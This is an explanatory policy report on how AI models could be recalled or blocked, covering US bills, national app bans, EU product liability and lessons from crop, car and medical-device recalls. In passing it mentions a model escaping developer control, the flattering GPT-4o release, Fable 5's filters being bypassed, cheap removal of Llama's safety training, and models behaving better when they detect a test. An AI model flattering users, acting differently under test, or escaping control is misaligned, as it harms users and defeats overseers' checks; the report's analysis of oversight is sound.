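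The MONITOR Act would change who bears the burden of proof. Under a licensing system, a developer must satisfy the regulator before release, so a model stays off the market while its safety is in doubt. Anthropic's draft would leave such a model on the market unless the government could show a court that a catastrophe was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

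If Anthropic was right that the Fable 5 flaw was minor, the government could not have met the draft's standard for ordering a recall. Nor could it have forced OpenAI to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, however many users that version harmed, because flattery is not one of the three permitted causes. OpenAI withdrew it voluntarily.

The SAFE AI Act sets a less exact test. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power as "targeted" and promises due process and fines for violations. Neither this announcement nor Transformer's comparison explains how certain the Commerce Secretary would have to be that the danger was real. That matters as much as how great the danger is, because a judge who asks only whether an official had some reasonable basis will uphold far more orders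 than one who asks whether the danger was more likely than not.

The bill's emergency power would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. During that time, the government could halt models before the testing system meant to supply the evidence was running. This could repeat the problem of June 2026, although the order would at least rest on a law Congress wrote for the purpose.

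Other proposals overlap with these. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, The Next Web, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combines a blocking power with a duty of care for AI companies and would override state laws. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act let the government suspend a model's development as well as its release, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (*AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, Roll Call, 2026).

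Blocking powers can do little about weights that are already public. A block is most useful before publication, when the approval and testing requirements in the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts could stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. After publication, an order could at most make the developer and American download sites stop supplying the model. A Chinese developer such as Z.ai could ignore an American order unless it had business in the United States to lose.

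The kill switch bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). A developer can't do that with weights that anyone can run offline, so applying the requirement to open-weight models without an exception would in effect ban the publication of the most powerful ones.

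Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Meanwhile, the White House is adding requirements without legislation. Its AI task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Blocking a model in one country

A government that can't make a foreign developer withdraw a model can try to block its own population from using it. Several have done so, mostly under privacy law or rules on online content.

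| Country and model | What the government did | How long it lasted | What people could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, DeepSeek | Ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data; the app left Italian app stores | Open-ended, from 30 January 2025 | The website, at least at first; downloaded weights |
| South Korea, DeepSeek | Had the company suspend new app downloads | 15 February to 28 April 2025 | The website and apps already installed; downloaded weights |
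| Indonesia, Grok | Blocked access to the chatbot | 10 January to 1 February 2026 | X, the social network that includes Grok; Grok itself through a VPN |
| Malaysia, Grok | Blocked access to the chatbot | 11 to 23 January 2026 | The same |

Italy's privacy regulator acted against DeepSeek after the company told it that European law did not apply to it. South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' information abroad without proper consent, including what they typed into the app. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and the app returned to Korean app stores after about ten weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Both governments restored access after promises of better safeguards.

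These blocks were a weak way to remove a model. A VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country, defeats most of them. The blocks on DeepSeek's app did not affect R1's weights, so a company in Milan or Seoul could legally run R1 on its own computers or use it through an American cloud company. Blocking only the app made sense for privacy, since a local copy sends no data to China, but it would not protect against a model whose answers were dangerous.

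The blocks worked better as pressure, because a company that wants a country's customers has a reason to negotiate. Grok was available again in Malaysia within two weeks. The same pressure would do little to a developer that releases its weights for free.

### Who pays when a model causes harm?

Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, so people injured by a model have to claim compensation separately. Europe's rules for such claims are about to change.

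The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A person claiming compensation has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless. The damage can be an injury, a recognised psychological illness, harm to private property, or the loss of personal data files. A company can't avoid this liability with a clause in its terms of service.

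Most people could not prove a defect in a model with billions of weights, so the directive makes it easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court may also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the damage, where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

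A court deciding these claims may take a recall into account when judging whether a product was defective, though a recall is not proof by itself. This could make some companies reluctant to announce one. But a maker stays responsible for defects that arise from software under its control after the sale, including a missing safety update, so a developer that knows about a dangerous fault and does nothing risks more claims as time passes. For hosted models, where a fix can reach everyone within hours, this risk will probably outweigh the reluctance to announce a recall.

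American law is less settled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on whether such an app is a product. The SAFE AI Act would go further than either system by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would cover cases like the 2026 test break-ins, in which the companies harmed had never been the developer's customers.

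### Who pays when a model disappears?

Most of the losses from StarLink corn were financial, and the same may be true of AI recalls. If a developer withdraws a model that runs a shop's customer service, the shop loses sales but nobody is injured. The new European directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so who bears them usually depends on the contract.

Contracts for hosted models typically favour the supplier. They let the supplier suspend the service to comply with the law or deal with a security risk, and they limit what it owes customers, often to about a year's fees. A company that pays $50,000 a year for a model might lose $1 million during a long suspension and recover at most $50,000. If the government ordered the suspension, the company might recover nothing. A large bank can negotiate better terms, such as a minimum notice period or help moving to another model, but a small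 shop generally can't.

Customers may also have to pay to comply with an order. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the export restrictions could affect any business whose software sent requests to Fable 5. If access had been restored only for Americans, such a business would have had to find every internal tool that used the model and check the nationality of the employees using each one.

Insurance covers only part of the cost of a recall. Traditional recall policies pay for notifying customers and for collecting and destroying goods, among other things, but these are minor costs when a company switches off a hosted model. Cyber insurance may cover a business for some outages, but many policies exclude those that a government orders. In January 2026, the American insurance data company Verisk introduced standard wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability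 policies. Some insurers sell specialist AI cover, such as Munich Re's policies that pay out if an AI system performs worse than promised.

Insurers have good reason to be careful, because a single recall can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing the model it relies on. If these losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, and rarely more than 20. If all 1,000 companies use the same model, the average is still 10 a year, but all 1,000 claim at once, in about one year out of a hundred. The insurer has to hold enough money for that year, which makes the cover expensive. It could reduce the risk by insuring users of several developers' models or charging less to companies with a tested substitute.

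### When someone has altered an open model

Several people or companies may contribute to a derivative model, and each can blame another. Suppose Meta publishes a Llama model, a hobbyist in Lyon trains it on medical textbooks and shares the result for free, and a start-up in Berlin builds that version into a paid app that gives a patient dangerous advice.

Under the new European directive, the patient could claim against the start-up, which made and sold the app. The hobbyist would probably not be liable, because the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The start-up can't use that exemption, since anyone who builds free software into a commercial product is responsible for any faults that software causes.

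Meta's liability is less certain. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, but the patient would have to show that the defect was already in Llama and that Meta supplied it commercially. It is unclear whether a free download counts as commercial supply when Meta profits indirectly from the model's popularity. Llama's licence also sets conditions that ordinary open-source licences don't, so the open-source exemption may not cover it.

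Someone who substantially changes a product and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer, but can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part they did not change. A car's new owner who replaced only the radio could prove this if the brakes later failed. It is harder to prove for a neural network, because further training may alter every weight slightly, and no part of the model is clearly the one that gives medical advice. Tests comparing the modified model with the original might show that the original gave the same dangerous answer, which would be the best evidence available.

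Commission guidelines on the AI Act from July 2025 treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the change uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original. Most fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that. Researchers who undid a large Llama model's safety training for less than $200 would have been far below the threshold, so the Commission could not have used Article 93 against them. The threshold spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but because it is based on computing power rather than danger, it can miss changes that remove a model's safeguards.

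The people most likely to do serious harm with an altered model are the least likely to compensate their victims. A fraudster who strips a model's safeguards is liable for the fraud under ordinary law, but victims first have to find him, and he may have spent the money. If he used stolen weights, the developer can argue that it never put that copy on the market, which is a defence under the directive. The victims might then have to rely on their own insurance.

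## Which recall practices from crops, cars and medical devices would work for AI?

Compensation comes after the harm, but regulators of crops, cars and medical devices also have ways to find a faulty product sooner and remove more of it from use. Some of these would work for AI, although a practice that works for a hosted model may achieve nothing once the weights are public.

### Where the crop comparison breaks down

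Taylor and Tick explain why StarLink was harder to control than an ordinary pesticide. A farmer sprays a chemical on a crop according to a label, and some of it washes off or breaks down before harvest. StarLink's insecticide was part of the plant, so it went wherever the corn went. Similarly, taking away a hacking manual that a user gave a chatbot removes the problem, but an ability that the model learned in training stays in every copy of the weights.

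In other ways, models are easier to control than corn. Pollen can carry a gene into a neighbour's field without anyone's help, whereas weights reach a new computer only when a person or a program copies them. Anthropic was also able to switch off Fable 5, which nobody could have done with the StarLink corn in every grain elevator.

People may hide an AI model on purpose. Someone with stolen weights may rename the files, retrain the model or try to remove its watermark. By contrast, farmers who had grown StarLink corn had little reason to disguise it, and the buy-back paid them to hand it over.

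A harmful ability is also harder to test for than a gene. A laboratory can look for a crop event's DNA sequence, but two models can both give good instructions for making a poison without sharing any weights. Investigators can check whether a file is a copy of a particular model, but to find out what the model can do, they have to try it, and a failed attempt may only mean that they asked in the wrong way.

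Engineered crops also offer a warning about public trust. *Genetically Modified Organisms*, a Stanford essay subtitled "A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance", opens by describing genetic engineering in terms that could fit AI. The technology promises longer lives and less poverty, and most scientists and policy makers consider it safe, but some commentators warn of planet-wide catastrophe. Rice 601 is not known to have harmed anyone, yet American growers lost much of their export trade because of it. An AI developer could likewise lose customers for all its models because of a fault in one. That is a good reason to handle recalls openly, but it doesn't show which recall methods work.

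### A test handed over before release

After StarLink, the EPA began requiring a quick test for the modified gene before registering an engineered pesticide. Before releasing a model, an AI developer could similarly give an independent laboratory the means to recognise it. These might include file hashes, any watermark key and several secret prompts that trigger planted responses. Investigators could then identify the model without the developer's help, even if the company had closed.

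The deposit would be most useful for stolen and public weights, because investigators have no logs to consult. The developer of a hosted model already knows what it is running, though the laboratory could use the deposit to check an unofficial reseller. The rule should also cover models that a developer trained but decided not to release. Bt10 corn and rice 601 were products their makers had chosen not to sell, and a thief may want an unreleased model more than a public one.

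Further training can weaken a watermark, and a distilled model may not carry the planted responses. The laboratory would also become a target, because anyone who stole the secret prompts could train the model to stop answering them. The developer should probably keep the reference copy of the weights for the same reason and let the laboratory supervise comparisons. The deposit would still put little burden on a developer and would not affect honest users. It would only identify a model, so somebody else would have to show that the model was harmful.

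### Testing by outsiders

Activists found StarLink by sending taco shells to a laboratory. An AI testing body could similarly test popular services and derivative models by regularly buying access to the services and downloading the models. Crop regulators never fully developed this practice. In 2008, GAO found that the three American agencies regulating engineered crops had no coordinated programme for monitoring them after they went on sale, and recommended that they create one.

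The sampling formula for corn also works for some AI faults. If testers send a chatbot 4,600 randomly chosen requests and get no harmful answers, they can be 99% confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is harmful. However, a service that answers 10 million requests a day could still be giving almost 10,000 harmful answers. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble those of real users. A random sample could therefore detect a common fault, such as flattery, but would be a poor way to find out what a determined criminal could get from the model. Testers have to attack the safeguards deliberately to learn that.

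Outside testing suits hosted and public models. Testers can't reach a stolen copy on a private server, and they can reach a licensed copy inside a bank only if the contract allows it. A dishonest service could give known testers a safer version, so testers should use ordinary accounts. A model that behaves better when it detects a test is a more serious problem, because using ordinary accounts won't solve it.

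### Refusing approvals that depend on keeping uses apart

The EPA stopped approving corn for animal feed only because the grain trade couldn't keep it out of human food. An AI regulator could likewise refuse to approve a model that is safe only when certain people use it, unless someone can enforce that restriction.

This rule fits public weights best. Even weights that a developer gives only to selected people can leak, as Meta's LLaMA did. The rule would often be too strict for hosted models, because a host can offer different versions to different users, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This separation can fail, as it did when Fable 5's filters were bypassed, but the host can then close accounts or strengthen the filters. A regulator could therefore reasonably grant split approval to a hosted model but not to published weights. For licensed copies, the decision should depend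 on how well the customer protects the files and whether anyone audits that protection.

Taylor and Tick worried that a blanket refusal would block useful crops, and the same objection applies here. A university can't study a model's weights through a chatbot. The rule would also fail if someone stole a hosted model's weights, because the thief would then have the restricted version. A regulator should therefore consider how well the host protects its servers before granting a split approval.

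Somebody also needs the power to refuse deployment. IDM's *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years* recommends Australia's gene technology regulator as a model for AI. It criticises a government proposal that would have let AI developers decide whether their own systems were high-risk. That criticism is fair, but an Australian regulator could do little about a foreign developer that published its model's weights elsewhere.

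### Tolerating the last traces

The AI equivalent of a tolerance for traces would be a rule for when a recall is finished. An authority might close the case once the main download sites and cloud companies have removed a model and the known business users have replaced it, even if some hobbyists still have copies. This would free investigators to work on something else. The rule would apply mainly to public and leaked models, because a host can switch off every copy it runs.

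The rule makes sense if the harm depends on how many people use the model. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice does less damage as its users move to something better. The rule would be dangerous for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A tortilla with only a trace of StarLink corn contained a smaller dose of Cry9C, but the last copy of a model is as capable as the first. Anyone who has that copy can also upload it again, so the authority should be able to reopen a case.

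USDA's policy on traces excluded plants that produce drugs or industrial compounds. An AI rule could similarly exclude models that give serious help with weapons, and require searches for them to continue for as long as practical.

### Money for the clean-up

Aventis could afford the StarLink corn buy-back, but a small AI company might go bankrupt paying for a recall. Regulators could require developers to buy insurance or set money aside before releasing a model. If 2,000 businesses ran a faulty model and each needed $5,000 of help to replace it, the insurance or reserve would have to cover $10 million. The money could also pay for testing the model's derivatives, since nobody may otherwise have a reason to test them.

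A buy-back would not work for model weights, because someone paid to delete a file can secretly keep a copy, whereas a farmer who sold his StarLink corn no longer had it. Other people might also download the model just to claim the money. Paying for a replacement makes more sense, because users gain something only if they switch.

The practice fits licensed and hosted models best, since their customers are known and can show what the change cost them. Hobbyists who publish derivatives could not afford to contribute and would need an exemption, so the fund would not cover some harmful derivatives. A fund also can't recover anything from a thief, and a large enough disaster would exhaust it.

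### How much do ordinary recalls achieve?

In 2017, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that consumers had returned, repaired or otherwise corrected only about 6% of the recalled household goods they had bought. The share no longer in use is probably higher, because people who throw away a faulty toaster rarely tell the maker.

Car recalls do much better. American carmakers have to notify owners by first-class post and offer a free repair. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), from the country's road safety regulator, examined recalls from 2010 to 2022. It found that major carmakers had repaired 61% of the vehicles by the fifth quarter of the recall. The annual figure ranged from 52% to 69%. The agency calculates the rate as

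completion rate = vehicles repaired / (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

A developer could calculate a similar rate for licensed copies of a model, but not for public weights, because nobody knows how many copies exist. Carmakers can reasonably leave stolen cars out of the rate because they can't find them to repair, but leaving out stolen copies of an AI model could hide the most dangerous ones.

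NHTSA's finding that newer cars are more likely to get repaired in a recall probably applies to AI too. The completion rate was about 84% when the oldest vehicle in a recall was at most three years old, about 63% when it was four to nine, and 34% when it was ten or more. (The agency's summary table swaps the last two figures, but its year-by-year figures indicate that this is an error.) One likely reason is that older cars have changed owners and no longer go back to the dealer. Similarly, someone who downloaded a model last week is more likely to see a warning than someone who got it from a friend two years ago.

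Carmakers typically fixed about 80% of recalled vehicles when a repair was ready within 60 days, compared with about 50% when it took a year. The delay may not explain the whole difference, because the huge Takata airbag recalls involved both old cars and parts shortages. Still, a developer that offers corrected weights along with its warning will probably persuade more people to stop using the model than one that only tells them to stop.

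### Repairs sent over the air

Carmakers can now fix some faults with over-the-air updates, which they send directly to the vehicle through a mobile or Wi-Fi network. Envorso's *Over-the-Air (OTA) Update Status* (2026) dates the first widely recognised recall of this kind to 2014, when Tesla fixed voltage fluctuations that could start fires. In the first quarter of 2026, 15 of 39 American software recalls allowed remote repair, covering 82% of the 7 million vehicles involved, according to AutoSoftToday's *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup*.

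Remote repairs reach more vehicles because owners don't have to make a trip to a dealer. Drive Tesla Canada, an enthusiasts' site, describes Tesla's completion rates as almost perfect, compared with 50% to 70% for recalls that need a dealer. The site favours Tesla and gives no exact figure for it, but AutoSoftToday also reports that remote repairs consistently have higher completion rates.

A remote repair works only if the maker has a list of the devices, each device is connected, and the owner accepts the update. A hosted model meets all these conditions, because the devices are the host's own servers and users can't refuse the change. An AI app on a phone usually meets them if the phone is online and installs updates automatically. A bank with a licensed copy of a model might accept updates only after its staff have tested them, which could take weeks.

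A downloaded model normally meets none of the conditions. A developer could distribute it with a program that checks for updates, but only willing users would leave the checks on. Automatic updates would also let a hacker who took over the update system install a harmful model on every connected machine.

### Did the repair work?

A vehicle recall can be completed without curing the fault, because completion only shows that vehicles received the remedy. In several recent software recalls, the repair failed or its effectiveness was in doubt.

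| Recall | Vehicles | Remedy | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, driver attention, December 2023 | About 2 million | Remote update, starting the same month | Inquiry in April 2024 after crashes in updated cars |
| Volvo, rear-view cameras, May 2025 | 413,151 | Software update | A new recall in December 2025 |
| Waymo, stopped school buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Update completed before the formal recall | Inquiry in November 2026 after more incidents |
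| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Still in development; no freeway rides meanwhile | Too early to judge |

Tesla's recall concerned Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. The update added more warnings for inattentive drivers. When NHTSA opened its inquiry, it noted that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. So a car could count as repaired with some of the new protection switched off.

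According to AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*, Volvo had repaired 92.56% of the recalled cars when it had to start again with different software, which reset the completion rate to zero.

Waymo runs its driverless taxis itself, so no outside owner can refuse an update. By 17 November 2025 it had updated every vehicle affected by a fault that could make them pass stopped school buses. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo filed the formal recall on 10 December. NHTSA later found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, and it opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

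Those incidents show that the update did not end the problem, though it may have reduced it. NHTSA's earlier investigation began in October 2025, so most of the period it covered came after the update. To judge how well the update worked, the agency would have to compare incidents per mile, or per school bus encountered, before and after the update.

Waymo has also had repeated trouble on freeways. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis after some drove into closed construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports. On 11 November, California barred its driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Later that month it issued two more recalls, one for cars that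 entered closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes. Waymo said this fault had caused no collisions or injuries, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

A simple calculation shows why completion rates can mislead. Suppose a repair reaches a share *c* of the vehicles and prevents a share *e* of the incidents in each. If all the vehicles are equally likely to have an incident, the recall prevents

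*c* × *e*

of the total. A dealer recall that reaches 61% of cars with a perfect repair prevents 61% of incidents. A remote update that reaches every car but is only half effective prevents 50%.

Developers of hosted models have the same difficulty as Waymo. They can update every copy within hours, but changing a neural network's behavior may make a mistake less common without eliminating it. Returning to an earlier version is safer if that version didn't have the fault, as was the case with GPT-4o.

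Two practices from these cases would suit hosted models well. One is to stop the risky use while the company works on a repair, as Waymo did by keeping its cars off freeways. A developer could stop a model from sending emails but let it continue to summarise documents. The other is for regulators to check the repair afterwards. American carmakers report on each recall for eight quarters and then annually for three years, and NHTSA can re-examine the repair if incidents continue. An AI developer could report how often the fault had recurred, which would be more useful to a regulator than the share of servers it had updated.

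### What medical recalls add

The FDA also regulates medical devices and has cleared hundreds that use AI, mostly for reading scans. It counts corrections as well as removals as recalls, so a maker can recall a device by updating its software. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 such devices (6.3%), some several times. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which counted recalls differently, found recalls for 43 of 903 (4.8%).

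Lee and colleagues found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared by the same route. In Ren and colleagues' study, half of the devices had been on the market for more than 458 days when they were recalled. Developers often replace general-purpose models faster than that, so a similar fault in a chatbot might be found only after the developer had retired the model. Developers should therefore keep enough records to investigate models they no longer offer.

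Testing before release seems to reduce recalls. Ren and colleagues found that makers recalled 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. Other features of the devices may explain part of the difference. When the researchers adjusted for those, the evidence was weaker, and the range of plausible results included no effect. Lee and colleagues, who adjusted for fewer features, found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without clinical validation.

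Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming evidence. This could work for a hosted model, whose developer would have to show after a year that harmful answers were as rare as it had predicted. It could also work for a licensed model if the contract required customers to stop using it when the clearance expired. For public weights, an expiry date would work only if users chose to obey it.

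The fault may also lie in how people use the product. Ren and colleagues found reports of usage problems for 31 devices, and makers had recalled 12 of these. The numbers are small, and the same problem could have caused both the report and the recall. But people use chatbots for far more purposes than they use scanner software, so some AI recalls may need to change the instructions or block certain uses, as well as change the model.

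Even the makers of a recalled device may not know what went wrong. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined 162 recalls. The makers blamed software design for 42% of them and were still investigating the cause of another 23%. Recalls can also stay open for years. When Lee and colleagues finished collecting data, 59% of the recalls in their study were unresolved, including 20 that were more than three years old.

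These studies probably miss many repairs, because makers don't label every software update as a recall. A developer that hosts a chatbot can fix it without telling anyone. But a hospital whose software misread scans for six months needs to know which patients to call back, even if the maker has already fixed the software. A company that has used a faulty model to write code for six months needs a similar warning. Developers should therefore have to announce serious faults even when users don't need to install anything.
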